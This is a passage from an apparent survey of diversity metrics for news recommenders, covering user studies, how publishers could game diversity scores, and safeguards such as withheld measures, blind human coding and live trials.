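*D-RDW* explicitly uses party mentions as a proxy for viewpoints, and it uses the same labels to build and score the lists. The flat category scores therefore show that the score on an optimized label can improve without another kind of variety increasing. They don't show that viewpoint variety stayed flat, because categories aren't viewpoints either.

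The quotas may even have increased viewpoint exposure. About 79% of the articles in the dataset mention no political party or politician, so a random list of 20 would contain about four that do, while the quotas require 12. Readers of a list that meets the quotas would see much more politics, and probably some positions they would otherwise have missed, but nobody has read the lists to check.

### User studies and live news sites

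User studies can detect effects that labels don't capture. Heitz, Lischka and colleagues (2022), in *Benefits of Diverse News Recommendations for Democracy*, tested diversified recommendations in a news app they built. These performed about as well for users as recommendations optimized for their preferences. The team also looked for effects beyond the app, including on people's political perspectives.

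*Deliberative Diversity for News Recommendations* (Heitz, Lischka and colleagues, 2023) reports a user study of a recommender designed around the deliberative model. The recommender gave small parties more exposure.

Readers' attitudes can be measured without relying on the reranker's labels, but they are a possible effect of viewpoint exposure, not a measure of it. A reader might change their mind after one persuasive article or keep the same view after ten opposing ones. A shift in attitudes would therefore suggest that the recommendations had an effect, but would not show how many positions readers had seen.

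In *Enhancing Diversity in News Recommendations Increases Click-Through Rates*, Verachtert, Falk and Bauer (2026) compared two approaches in a trial on the Dutch news site NU.nl, measuring variety, clicks and readers' impressions. The first, interleaving, takes the most relevant article from each topic in turn. The second starts with a longer list of relevant articles and repeatedly removes the one most similar to the rest, judged by either word counts or BERT embeddings.

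In the two-week trial, the BERT version reduced similarity within lists and increased clicks. In a follow-up study, readers also found its recommendations more relevant. These results are evidence against the common assumption that diversity must reduce engagement, and they contrast with the drop in clicks per set at Blendle.

The method removes similar articles, so the drop in similarity is not an independent finding. The clicks and the readers' answers are independent of the embeddings, but the researchers asked readers about variety and relevance, not about positions on an issue. Readers could reasonably call a list varied because it contained a football story, a film review and an election report.

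The trial also offers practical evidence against relying on topic labels. NU.nl has only six main topics. Interleaving guaranteed a spread of topics, but Verachtert and colleagues found that the second article from a topic was often very similar to the first, and that the last few topics were often irrelevant to the reader.

Even a well-diversified list may account for only a small part of what people read. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (Park, 2026) audited six months of activity in a mobile news app, covering 95,143 logged recommendations and 17,512 clicks. Of the clicks studied, 11.3% were on articles in that day's recommendation list, compared with 9.1% expected from a comparable selection of articles. People also reached articles through headlines, category pages, search and notifications.

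This limits what a reranker can do. Suppose 11% of clicks go to recommended articles, and a reranker raises the minority view's share of those clicks from 10% to 50%. If nothing else changes, its share of all clicks rises by only about 4.4 percentage points.

Park also found that people's clicks were more concentrated by category than their recommendations. To compare them fairly, the audit used random samples of each person's recommendations, equal in number to their clicks. The concentration index, the sum of squared category shares, was still 0.082 higher for clicks. If the recommendations had been spread evenly over five categories, a gap of that size would be equivalent to spreading clicks evenly over about 3.5. The audit was observational and had no viewpoint labels, so it doesn't show how a reranker would change this gap.

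### Varied lists for each reader, the same articles for everyone

A recommender can broaden what each person sees while narrowing what readers see as a whole. Suppose ten articles make ten different arguments about fuel duty, five on each side. If a recommender gives every reader the same two articles, one from each side, each person sees both sides but nobody sees the other eight arguments. If it instead gives each reader two random articles from one side, all ten arguments circulate, but no reader sees both sides.

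Some measurements on news suggest this trade-off. At Blendle, the reranker that raised the score for each list also concentrated recommendations on fewer articles. In the Ekstra Bladet experiment described earlier, bringing each list closer to equal category shares also reduced the number of articles that reached any reader.

Quotas can cause this when suitable articles are scarce. Only 0.41% of the articles in the *D-RDW* data mention both governing and opposition parties, but the quotas reserve three places in every list of 20 for them. If that percentage also holds in the test pool of about 4,400 articles, about 18 articles qualify, and each would have to appear in one of every six lists on average.

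Readers' lists do not always become more alike, however. The fragmentation score, which falls as readers see more of the same stories, was 0.394 for D-RDW and 0.610 for LSTUR alone. It was 0.612 when Greedy-KL reranked LSTUR's recommendations using the same quotas. An editor who follows the deliberative model may welcome lower fragmentation, because people need some stories in common to debate them.

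*The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when recommenders learn from choices they have influenced. It simulates two years of shopping on Amazon and listening on the music service Last.fm, with eight recommenders that retrain every month. The simulations vary the adoption rate, which is the probability that a person picks a recommended item instead of choosing independently.

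In the simulations, people who relied more on recommendations often ended up with more evenly spread consumption, especially on Last.fm. On Amazon, total demand usually became more concentrated. With one recommender, the Gini coefficient of total demand rose from 0.71 when nobody followed recommendations to 0.95 when everyone always did.

Tracking the same simulated people over time, however, showed that individual diversity fell month after month at every adoption rate. A single comparison at the end would have missed this, because diversity started higher under high adoption and then declined too. A short trial of a news reranker could likewise record the initial gain and end before the decline.

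Recommendations may not account for the entire decline. The simulation included an adoption rate of zero and drew 40% of the options for independent choices from items the person had often consumed before. That 40% assumption alone could narrow habits.

With one recommender in the Last.fm simulations, people's listening became more evenly spread, but the tracks gained almost no new listeners. A more even spread usually suggests exploration, but Barlacchi and colleagues interpret this result as people redistributing their attention among music they already knew. The equivalent in news would be a reader who divides their time more evenly between familiar columnists. However, these are simulations of shopping and music, none of the recommenders had a diversity objective, and news articles go out of date far faster than songs.

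### How much evidence is direct

None of these studies directly demonstrates the central claim, that a reranker can raise a viewpoint score without people who read the articles finding more positions in them. The studies that optimized labels for frames or parties did not have people read the articles and assess their positions, and the field trials measured clicks, relevance or general variety. *Informfully Recommenders* also uses only offline data in its experiments, although it calls user studies "the ultimate test for any recommender system".

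Studies of news recommendation directly support the weaker claim that one diversity measure can rise while another stays flat or falls. At Ekstra Bladet, party balance improved but category variety did not. At Blendle, frame distance rose as the number of publishers fell. The dynamic reranker described earlier nearly doubled a representation score with almost no change in the variety of party labels. In each case, though, the second measure was also a proxy.

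Extending this to viewpoints is an inference based on the calculations in earlier sections, classifiers' measured error rates, and experiments in other fields, such as the chess rankings in which wrong gender labels left women with less exposure. This evidence makes the failure plausible, particularly where labels are poor and the reranker is aggressive, but doesn't establish how common it is on news sites.

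The same gap in the evidence weakens the case for rerankers. Without independent readers, a publisher whose representation score rises can't tell whether its audience encountered more viewpoints, the same number or fewer.

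## How publishers and content creators adapt to diversity ranking

The experiments described so far took the supply of articles as given. On a real service, publishers can see which articles the recommender promotes and change what they submit. A reranker that broadens viewpoint exposure in its first week may benefit readers less once publishers learn what it rewards.

Vrijenhoek and colleagues warn of "gamification of the metrics" in their advice to news organizations that want to adopt RADio. They say an organization that builds such metrics into a live system has to construct and monitor them carefully, and can't leave this to its technical team. They give no example, so it's unclear from their warning how an outsider would game a metric or when doing so would be worthwhile.

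### The price of a tag and the price of a viewpoint

Suppose a publisher supplies articles to a news aggregator, and all its articles about a new tax support the tax. The aggregator's reranker gives extra places to articles with rare labels. An extra place earns the publisher 5, changing an article's label costs 1, and commissioning an article with a different viewpoint costs 20.

| Choice | Cost | Earnings | Profit |
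|---|---|---|---|
| Change nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Retag an article | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Commission a different viewpoint | 20 | 5 | −15 |

The publisher changes its tags. The diversity score rises, and readers get the same articles as before.

Making places more valuable doesn't change this decision. If a place earned 25, commissioning would bring a profit of 5, but retagging would bring 24. Checking the tags can stop the retagging, but it doesn't make commissioning profitable. If editors catch a share $q$ of the false tags and refuse those articles a place, retagging earns $5(1-q)-1$, which is negative once they catch more than 80%. Commissioning an article would still lose the publisher 15.

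Other changes would make the new viewpoint the best choice:

- A place earns 25, and editors catch more than 76% of false tags. Commissioning then earns 5 and retagging earns less.
- The publisher can license an existing article for 3 instead of commissioning one for 20, and editors catch half the false tags. Licensing then earns 2 and retagging 1.5.
- The new article also brings in subscriptions worth more than 19. Commissioning then beats retagging even if nobody checks the tags.

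Retagging becomes less profitable as more publishers do it, but by the time it stops being profitable, falsely tagged articles have taken most of the places meant for the rare view. Suppose the reranker reserves five places for a rare label and fills them at random from the articles that carry it. A place is worth 5 to a publisher, and a false tag costs 1. At first, only five articles carry the label, and all of them express the rare view. Other publishers add false tags until 25 articles compete for the five places, at which point the expected gain from a tag has fallen to its cost. On average, only one of the five places then goes to an article with the rare view, but a metric that counts labels gives the same score as before.

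### Four cheap ways to look different

The easiest way for a publisher to adapt depends on which feature the metric uses. If it uses topic labels, a publisher can file four articles about fuel duty under politics, transport, environment and personal finance instead of putting them all under politics. In a list of those four articles, topic entropy rises from 0 to 2 bits although the text is unchanged. Some retagging is honest, since a fuel duty story may well belong under transport, which makes dishonest retagging harder to spot.

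If the metric compares words, outlets that carry the same agency report can each reword it so that their versions score as different. Synonyms have less effect on embeddings, but a writer can still shift them by changing an article's style or length, or by opening with an unrelated anecdote.

If the metric counts parties, quoting one sentence from an opposition politician will change the label of an article that otherwise argues the government's case. Under RADio's Wikipedia rule, quoting a passer-by would raise the alternative voices score in the same way. Adding a quotation is less clearly gaming than adding a false tag, because the quotation gives readers some information. A reporter who calls an opponent for one sentence may also hear a substantive argument to include.

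The fourth move is to spread one newsroom's articles over several sites, which inflates metrics that count sources. If an aggregator allows each site two articles per page, an owner with one site can fill two places, while an owner with five can fill ten. A page filled by those five sites has a source entropy of 2.32 bits, although a single newsroom wrote all of it. New sites also have no track record, so their reliability is harder to judge.

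All four moves follow from the way the metrics work. They are not reports of what publishers have done.

### Gaming and real improvement

Computer scientists study this as strategic classification, in which people change their features to get a better decision from an algorithm. Some of this work distinguishes gaming, which raises a score without serving the score's purpose, from improvement, which raises the score and serves its purpose. A student can raise an exam grade by memorizing the teacher's favorite questions, which is gaming, or by learning the subject, which is improvement. In the cost example, retagging is gaming and commissioning is improvement.

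In *Clickbait vs. Quality*, Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024) model creators who choose both how much to invest in quality and how much to use gaming tricks such as clickbait. Both raise engagement, but tricks do so with less effort. Users like quality, dislike tricks and skip anything that isn't worth their time.

The researchers look for an equilibrium, a state in which no creator can do better by changing strategy alone. At equilibrium, content with more clickbait also tends to have higher quality, and they found the same correlation in a Twitter dataset. Creators who add clickbait have to add quality too, or users will skip their work. As a result, the average quality of what users consume can fall when clickbait becomes harder to produce. Recommending by engagement can also leave users worse off than recommending at random.

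This link between tricks and quality probably would not hold for diversity metrics, which Immorlica and colleagues did not study. Readers can notice clickbait and leave, but few will check whether a story tagged as transport belongs there. A false tag therefore drives away hardly any readers, so the publisher doesn't need to improve the article to compensate.

### When competition produces variety

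Publishers sometimes have good reason to differ from one another even without a diversity bonus. *Supply-Side Equilibria in Recommender Systems* (Jagadeesan, Garg and Steinhardt, 2022) models when competing creators will specialize. Each user's tastes and each piece of content are represented as a list of numbers. The recommender shows every user the content that best matches their tastes, and creators earn from each user they win. Producing content costs its overall magnitude raised to a power β (beta), so a higher β makes it harder to excel at everything.

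The simplest case has two users with nothing in common. Content that gives one of them a value of $v$ costs $v^\beta$. Content that gives both of them that value has a magnitude of $\sqrt{2}\,v$, so it costs

$$(\sqrt{2}\,v)^\beta = 2^{\beta/2}\,v^\beta$$

Serving both users doubles the audience but costs only 1.4 times as much as serving one when β = 1, so general content is better value. When β = 4, it costs four times as much, so creators do better by specializing. The two options are equally good at β = 2, which is where Jagadeesan and colleagues found that the equilibrium changes from one genre to many. More generally, specialization depends on how much users differ and how costs rise, but not on the number of creators.

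Creators can also profit from specializing because specialists face less competition, whereas competition reduces profits to zero when all creators make the same genre. This resembles the case in which a new viewpoint brings in its own subscribers. However, a "genre" here can reflect any difference in what users like. One group of news readers might want football and another politics, and the creators who serve them would add topics without adding viewpoints.

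In *Modeling Content Creator Incentives on Algorithm-Curated Platforms*, Hron, Krauth and colleagues (2022) found that a recommender's settings can encourage or discourage niche content. In their model, creators compete for exposure, and a setting called temperature controls how strongly the recommender favors the best match. Suppose two articles match a reader's tastes with scores of 0.9 and 0.6. At a temperature of 0.1, the better match gets 95% of the exposure. At a temperature of 1, which could reflect deliberate exploration of other content, it gets 57%.

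In the model, more exploration discourages creators from serving niches. At high temperatures, where the recommender explores more, matching a particular audience closely brings little extra exposure, so creators all move toward the average user. At low temperatures they seek out and defend niches, although there may be no equilibrium, in which case they could keep changing their content indefinitely. Hron and colleagues simulated 10 and 100 creators competing for real users of MovieLens and Last.fm. At a temperature of 1, the creators converged on much the same content.

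This complicates the case for randomizing lists, which removes the reward for placing a few minority articles in prominent positions. If randomness also sends niche articles to many people who don't want them, fewer publishers may write them. But Hron and colleagues did not include diversification in their model, so it can't show how a reranker would change the outcome. They also assume that creators know everything about the system and fully control how it represents their content, and they call full control perhaps the least realistic of their assumptions.

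### Rewarding creators for varied content

Vrijenhoek points out that a recommender can never be more diverse than the pool it selects from. Eilat and Rosenfeld (2023) start from the same limitation in *Performative Recommendation*. They argue that rerankers diversify the presentation of content, but a lasting solution has to encourage people to create varied content.

They represent each item as an arrow of fixed length whose direction describes its content. The recommender's scoring rule makes some direction $\tilde v$ the most rewarding for a given creator, whose item currently points in direction $x$. Changing the item costs α (alpha) times the squared distance moved. The creator's best response is then

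$$x' = \frac{\tilde v + 2\alpha x}{\lVert \tilde v + 2\alpha x \rVert}$$

If the most rewarding direction is 60 degrees away, the creator turns the item by 51 degrees when α is 0.1, but by only 11 degrees when α is 2. If the recommender gives different creators different rewarding directions, their items move apart.

A recommender can lead creators to make different items only if the creators have different audiences. Eilat and Rosenfeld prove that, when creators can change their items without penalty, two items with the same potential users will become identical under any scoring rule. But if each item has one potential user that the other lacks, and the items share at least two others, some scoring rule can make them as different as the diversity measure allows. That result doesn't account for accuracy, and the researchers expect a real system to need larger differences between audiences.

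A test of the idea used Yelp data covering 236 users and 1,520 restaurants. It simulated the restaurants' responses over ten rounds and retrained the recommender in each round. The table shows how diversity, measured as ILD with cosine distance, changed when α was 0.1.

| What the recommender optimized | Change in diversity |
|---|---|
| Accuracy only | Fell by about 40% |
| Accuracy, followed by MMR reranking | Only marginally better than accuracy alone |
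| Accuracy and the diversity of current items | Kept about 80% of the initial level |
| Accuracy and the diversity expected after restaurants respond | Doubled |

The last two methods had ranking accuracy about 13% below the best possible. When the researchers removed the diversity reward after five rounds, diversity dropped at once, so the effects of a publisher's short campaign might disappear when it ends. When changes carried a larger penalty, with α at 2, rewarding current diversity eventually worked as well as anticipating the responses, but took longer.

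These results are the strongest case in this literature for using incentives to create variety, but they depend on an assumption that rules out retagging. Eilat and Rosenfeld treat every change to an item's features as a real change to the item, so when a restaurant's features change, users may like it more or less than before. In the cost example, a publisher can change the features the recommender sees at a cost of 1 and leave the article alone, so the same reward would produce varied tags. Even real changes could leave viewpoints clustered at the extremes, since the diversity score is a form of ILD.

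### Two diversity rules with opposite effects

How a ranking rule defines diversity also affects what publishers write. Reinman, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2026) compare two rules for search engines in *Stability in Competitive Search with Results Diversification*. Each publisher writes one document for the same query, which has several aspects a user might care about. The first rule, xQuAD, rewards coverage by favoring documents on aspects that higher-ranked results cover poorly. The second, xMMR, which is related to MMR, rewards novelty by favoring documents that differ from those already ranked.

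A small calculation with their formulas shows how the coverage rule can fail. Suppose users who search for "fuel duty" are equally likely to want the case against it, at position 0 on a line, or the case for it, at position 1. A document's similarity to each case is 1 minus the squared distance between them. A document in the middle scores 0.75 on both, while a document at either end scores 1 on one and 0 on the other, an average of 0.5. The first publisher therefore chooses the middle.

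That document covers both cases equally well, so the coverage rule multiplies each by 0.25. A second publisher gets 0.19 for another document in the middle and 0.13 for one at either end, so it does better by copying the first document, as does every publisher after it. Reinman and colleagues prove that all publishers will write the same document whenever the aspects are spread symmetrically around their average.

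That can harm readers if the middle document argues for a compromise, because nobody then reads either case in full. A document that sets out both cases avoids this problem by showing every reader both sides.

Under the novelty rule, an exact copy earns nothing, so the second publisher in the example would do slightly better with a document at either end, which earns 0.03. With two publishers, this rule always leads to a stable state with two different documents. With three or more, there may be no stable state, and the publishers could keep rewriting their documents indefinitely.

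As a remedy, Reinman and colleagues propose ranking each document by the benefit it would add for users, given the documents above it. This guarantees at least one stable state. The documents in that state differ in the novelty-based version, but they are still identical in the coverage-based version when the aspects are symmetric.

The researchers assume that publishers know the ranking rule and make only legitimate changes that don't reduce a document's quality. As in Eilat and Rosenfeld's work, the results describe how publishers would change their actual content, but don't cover faking a difference, which is easier.

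### Adaptation to other ranking rules

Evidence that people adapt to rankings comes mostly from ranking rules unrelated to diversity. Hron and colleagues cite press reports about a 2018 change to Facebook's main feed. Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained that the update was boosting junk and divisive content. The same reports linked the update to an increase in negative political messaging in Poland. Hron and colleagues also point to the search engine optimization industry, where some professionals specialize in managing the effects of Google's updates.

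Creators can adapt to a ranking system by changing the form of their work as well as its subject. Jagadeesan and colleagues cite reports that musicians have changed the length and structure of their songs in response to Spotify's algorithm and payment system. They also cite low-budget films made for specific audiences identified through personalization, a case where a ranking system may have encouraged variety.

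*Driving the Herd* (2021), a controlled experiment, shows that people can adapt to a ranking even when they misunderstand how it works. Students competed to have their documents ranked highly for a query. In some competitions, the researchers planted a document at the top that did not contain the query's words. The students knew that search engines usually reward those words, but they inferred that the planted document had won by leaving them out, so they cut the words from their own documents.

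The ranking function did reward the query's words, so some of those documents fell in the rankings. In the last round or two, the students started to put the words back. News publishers might likewise copy the visible features of articles that a reranker promotes, such as an unusual topic label, so keeping the formula secret would not necessarily prevent adaptation.

Publishers competing for rank often copy each other. Reinman and colleagues cite theoretical and experimental work in which publishers imitated documents that had previously ranked highly, and later work in which diversifying the results reduced this herding. The later finding supports diversity ranking, because publishers have less reason to copy the top document if copies are ranked lower.

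None of these cases shows a publisher gaming a news diversity metric. There may have been little to game so far, since Vrijenhoek writes that the metrics she helped develop are not yet part of a recommendation algorithm. She also writes that their effects on readers are unknown, and she lists Goodhart's law among the issues that need more thought before anyone uses the metrics for reranking.

Ordinary tests of a new recommender are also bad at detecting adaptation. Companies usually show two versions of a system to randomly chosen groups of users and compare the results. Hron and colleagues note that creators can't easily be divided this way, because the same article may appear in both versions, and that they often take time to respond. The short, small trial at Blendle, for example, gave publishers little reason or opportunity to change anything.

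### Aggregators and a publisher's own site

The cost example describes an aggregator, where outside publishers compete for places and keep what they earn. An aggregator usually has no newsroom, so it can reward publishers for supplying a missing viewpoint but can't assign a reporter to cover it. It also depends on outsiders for at least some of its information about each article.

Vrijenhoek notes that most news organizations fully control the content they produce and its quality, whereas social media platforms don't produce their own. If one article gains a place in the recommendations on a publisher's own site, another article from the same newsroom loses one. Retagging therefore gains the publisher nothing overall and leaves it worse off by 1.

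Individual desks may still benefit. If transport articles get more places in recommendation lists because the transport label is rare, an editor on the politics desk has a reason to label stories as transport. Predictable rankings make this easier. Vrijenhoek warns that a greedy reranker is likely to put the same category first in every list. An editor who notices the pattern will know which label to use.

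Internal targets create a similar temptation to relabel articles. Suppose managers want 30% of a site's political articles to carry an "opposition" label, and only 10 of 50 do. The newsroom can replace five of the others with newly commissioned articles at a total cost of 100, or retag five at a total cost of 5. Vrijenhoek and colleagues warn of "ethics-washing", in which an organization keeps a meaningless metric that only ticks a box. This can happen without anyone intending it, because staff under pressure may give every doubtful article the label that is running short.

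Many tags may not be deliberate choices. Vrijenhoek writes that journalists would ideally supply detailed information about their articles, but most don't have the time. If software assigns the labels, a news desk can't change them directly, although writers can still learn which names or phrases trigger them. Newsrooms have an advantage over aggregators because an editor who doubts a label can ask the colleague who wrote the article.

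## Safeguards against gamed diversity scores

A publisher can run several checks that don't depend on the score its reranker optimizes, though no check can rule out every failure described so far. The table lists these checks in the order a team might run them. Researchers have tried some on news, but none of the trials described here tested whether a viewpoint score still reflects viewpoint exposure when the checks are in use.

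| Step | Main failure it catches | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Written purpose and target | A score for something editors don't want | Workshops at one newspaper |
| Trivial lists | A score that rewards noise or irrelevance | Random baselines on news; other trivial lists only proposed |
| Withheld measure | Gains that exist only in the optimized labels | Second scores on news, but not for viewpoints |
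| Blind human coding | Mislabeled or repetitive articles | Proposed |
| Curve over λ | Too much optimization | Drawn on news for categories and publishers |
| Live trial | Lists that readers ignore | Run on news, but without counting viewpoints |
| Supply monitoring | Adaptation by publishers | Proposed |

Some remedies covered earlier, such as stricter classifier thresholds, attention estimates and reliability floors, belong in the reranker. The steps below test whether the resulting reranker works.

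### A purpose agreed with editors

Vrijenhoek and colleagues advise news organizations to start by bringing together technical, editorial and business staff and managers. This group should agree on what the recommender is for before choosing the feature, target and desired divergence. Everyone in it should also know what the chosen simplifications leave out.

At the Ekstra Bladet workshops, this process exposed two bad proxies before anyone optimized them. Participants had proposed measuring newsworthiness by the share of hard news. When Vrijenhoek and her co-researchers programmed that metric and showed them the results, the participants rejected it because what counts as newsworthy depends on the moment. Drones, for example, were a niche topic until people spotted Russian drones over Copenhagen. The researchers had also labeled an article "niche" if its page views were in the bottom quarter,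 a deliberately crude rule meant to start a discussion. One participant objected that an article with few views might just be bad.

Some participants also said that giving every party equal attention wasn't their job, so a reranker could have fully met a target for balanced party mentions without giving this newsroom what it wanted.

The workshops had seven to ten people at each session and took 68 working hours, not counting the researchers' time. The agreement may also need frequent revision. The participants wanted an up-to-date list of important topics, but said nobody at Ekstra Bladet would maintain one.

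A company can hold such workshops and ignore the results. *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020) recounts an example from the researcher Rachel Thomas about Sidewalk Labs, a Google subsidiary that consulted Indigenous people on a development plan. None of the consultation's 14 recommendations appeared in the 1,500-page final report. A publisher can make suggestions harder to ignore by recording each one and the reason for accepting or rejecting it.

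Participants may also have a stake in which metrics the group picks. *Relying on the Metrics of Evaluated Agents* (Wang, Jordan and colleagues, 2024) models people who know more than their evaluator about how to measure their own work. In the model, these people prefer to reveal metrics that single out the hardest tasks and conceal those that single out the easiest. A politics desk might therefore volunteer a label for difficult investigations but not one for rewritten press releases.

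### Trivial lists and scrambled labels

Before using a metric, a team can score some obviously bad lists, such as ten recipes, ten copies of the same agency report, or the earlier list with a lottery winner and a rescued dog. If any of them scores higher than a list presenting a balanced debate, the metric isn't ready to be a target. The test should also include the random baseline described earlier. The whole test takes a few hours because it needs no readers or new labels.

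A more demanding test is to shuffle the viewpoint labels among the articles in the pool and rerun the reranker. Each label still has the same number of articles, so the reranker can reach about the same diversity score even though the labels are now meaningless. If people who read the lists find as many positions with shuffled labels as with real ones, the real labels aren't helping the reranker diversify the lists.

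A list made by editors is another useful baseline, because a recommender's accuracy score is a poor guide to what it shows. Vrijenhoek describes a 2024 competition based on Ekstra Bladet's data in which the top entries predicted clicks about equally well, but news made up 42% of one entry's recommendations and 4% of another's.

Developers can defeat these tests by adjusting a metric until it rejects the bad lists they know about. Someone outside the team should therefore write new bad lists before each major change.

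### A measure withheld from the optimizer

A team can check for gaming by scoring the reranked lists with a second diversity measure, based on labels the reranker has never had access to. For example, if the reranker balances party mentions, the second measure could use stance labels from a separately trained classifier. If party balance improves but stance variety doesn't, the gain may be limited to the party labels.

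Public services offer a precedent for checking a target against a separate source. Thomas and Uminsky (2020), in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*, cite research on waiting-time targets in English emergency departments. According to official figures, staff saw 90% of patients within four hours, but only 69% of patients surveyed reported being seen that quickly. Patients' memories could account for some of the gap, but it would not have been visible in the official figures alone.

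Thomas and Uminsky recommend using a slate of metrics without combining them into one score. They cite the law firm Clifford Chance, which replaced billable hours with seven criteria for bonuses, on the theory that several measures are harder to game at once. For a reranker, this works only if some of the measures are left out of its objective, because a weighted sum of seven diversity scores is still a single target.

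*Balancing Domestic and Global Perspectives* (Sun, Zent and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the more usual practice. Its reranker matched newsletters to each reader's usual topics and to the day's mix of domestic and world news. To set the reranker's weights, the researchers tried 60 combinations and chose the best by a formula that gave 40% of the weight to accuracy and 30% to each of the two divergences the reranker was already minimizing. This method is reasonable when the goal is a mix of domestic and world news, because the tags are close to what the researchers wanted. If the goal were a mix of viewpoints, it would provide no independent check on the diversity score.

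A withheld measure requires at least a second set of labels, and it loses its value if developers keep consulting it. If they try 20 equally good versions of a reranker and the withheld score has a standard error of 0.07 positions per list, the best version will look about 0.13 positions better than average by luck alone. A colleague outside the team should therefore hold the labels and report results only on fixed dates.

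### How many lists people need to read

Labels from different programs can contain the same errors, so people eventually have to count the positions themselves, using the blind comparison described earlier. The lists should come from logs of what the site displayed, since lists generated for a test may differ from those readers saw.

The earlier estimate of 250 lists per system assumed that the two systems' lists came from unrelated visits. A paired design needs fewer, because coders compare the lists that both systems would produce for the same reader at the same moment. For an 80% chance of detecting an increase of δ (delta) positions at the 5% significance level, the number of visits is

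$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\cdot 2\sigma^2(1-\rho)}{\delta^2}$$

where σ is the standard deviation of positions per list and ρ (rho) is the correlation between the two lists from one visit. The table assumes a σ of 0.8 and a ρ of 0.5.

| Increase to detect | Unpaired lists, per system | Paired visits | Paired visits, 25 per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 positions | 40 | 20 | 45 |
| 0.2 positions | 250 | 125 | 275 |
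| 0.1 positions | 1,000 | 500 | 1,100 |

The last column adjusts for dependence between lists from the same day, which share articles. If the differences between systems have a correlation of 0.05 within a day, a test with 25 visits a day needs 1 + 24 × 0.05 = 2.2 times as many visits as it would if the lists were independent. Detecting an increase of 0.2 positions would then take 11 days.

Coders need to read each article only once, however many lists contain it. A newsroom with 200 new items a day would have at most 2,200 articles to code over those 11 days. At three minutes each, that is 110 hours per coder, and the study needs at least two coders to check that they agree.

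Raw agreement between coders can be misleading when most articles take the same side. If two coders each label 85% of articles "in favor" and 15% "opposed", they would agree on 74.5% by chance. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for chance agreement. If the coders actually agree on 90%, kappa is (0.90 − 0.745)/(1 − 0.745), or about 0.61 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

A team could also manipulate the definition of a position, for example by treating a 2% tax increase and a 3% tax increase as separate positions to raise the count. Editors should write the coding rules before anyone sees the reranked lists.

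*Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022) proposes training a model to predict how human raters would answer a question such as whether a set of articles includes constructive contributions from several perspectives. Such a model might be a better proxy than party names, but a reranker could still exploit its errors, so the publisher would need new human ratings of the lists the reranker chose using the model.

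### Where to stop raising λ

The team can now repeat the comparison at several values of λ, the weight on diversity. This invented example shows what a Goodhart effect would look like.

| λ | Optimized label score | Positions found by coders | Average relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.80 |
| 0.1 | 0.65 | 2.40 | 0.78 |
| 0.2 | 0.78 | 2.45 | 0.74 |
| 0.4 | 0.90 | 2.30 | 0.65 |
| 0.8 | 0.97 | 1.90 | 0.45 |

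The label score rises as λ increases, while the number of positions peaks at λ = 0.2 and ends below its starting value. With 125 paired visits, the difference between two settings has a standard error of about 0.07, so the coders' counts can't distinguish 0.1 from 0.2. A cautious rule is to use the lowest λ whose result is within one standard error of the best. Here that λ is 0.1, which also keeps more relevance than 0.2.

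Experiments on news have plotted similar curves for other features, including the number of publishers at Blendle and the share of articles that reached at least one reader at Ekstra Bladet. Nobody appears to have plotted one against positions counted by people.

The main drawback is that stronger settings bring in articles nobody has coded yet. The chosen λ can also go out of date if the candidate pool grows. Since the team picks λ using the coders' results, it should confirm the gain on days it didn't use for that choice.

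Another way to limit optimization is to choose at random among high-scoring lists instead of always taking the top one. Quantilizers, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016 and Thomas and Uminsky mention, work this way. Suppose a reranker picks at random from the top-scoring 10% of lists that an ordinary recommender might produce. If 1% of ordinary lists score high but contain only one viewpoint, the reranker has at most a 10% chance of choosing one of them. A reranker that always takes the top list could choose one every time. This protection depends on most ordinary lists being sound, and it gives up some of the available diversity.

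### Live trials and shared research platforms

A list that passes the coders' test may still fail with readers. Reiter-Haas and Lex argue that historical data can't settle how much diversity is right, partly because people differ in how much they accept. But reports of tests on real recommender systems are scarce, according to *Controlled Personalization in Legacy Media Online Services* (2025). *Calibrated Recommendations* (2025), a survey of methods that match lists to a target mix, found only one field test, in which calibration promoted less popular items without reducing the click-through rate.

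Shared platforms make such trials easier for researchers without a news site. *Evaluation-as-a-Service* (2015) describes NewsREEL, in which the recommendation company plista let research teams choose articles for readers of some of its clients' websites. The live part of NewsREEL ran from 2014 to 2017.

POPROX, a publicly funded US platform, has sent subscribers a personalized daily newsletter of Associated Press (AP) stories since January 2025. Higley, Burke and colleagues (2025) explain in *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us* that subscribers have already consented to take part in research. Researchers still have to supply their own recommender, computing power and ethics approval, according to *POPROX Brings Recommender-Systems Experiments Out of the Offline Lab*. Because all the articles come from the AP, the platform may suit tests of topic variety better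 than tests of opposing opinions.

Sun and colleagues ran a five-week trial on POPROX with 120 readers in 2025. One group's newsletters matched readers' usual topics, and a second group's also matched the day's mix of domestic and world news. For a third group, which got the second version, a language model also rewrote some headlines and summaries to connect them with the reader's interests. Balancing domestic and world news increased the variety of what people saw and clicked, while the rewritten previews had mixed effects.

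Before the trial, 24 internal users tested the newsletters and caught a problem that an automatic measure of text quality had missed. The language model had linked a report of Virginia Giuffre's death to a story about new leadership at 7-Eleven, as stories of "determination". The researchers then limited previews to more closely related articles. The episode supports Thomas and Uminsky's advice to combine metrics with people's accounts, since nobody would have thought to write a metric for that mistake. Higley and colleagues also rely largely on what they call "taste-testing" POPROX's recommendations, though they don't find this entirely satisfactory.

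A trial with 40 people per group has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is at least 0.63 standard deviations. With 5,000 people per group, the trial could detect a difference of 0.06 standard deviations. POPROX aims for about 10,000 subscribers, enough for two groups of that size, but doesn't appear to publish its current number.

Reader surveys can't replace human coding. Vrijenhoek cites several studies in which readers struggled to tell diversified recommendations from ordinary ones. She also reports that a test of different versions of the alternative voices metric found at best small effects on support for goals such as tolerance. A team that wants a favorable result can end a trial early or pick the best of many outcomes afterwards, so it should publish its main outcome and end date in advance.

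### Monitoring the supply

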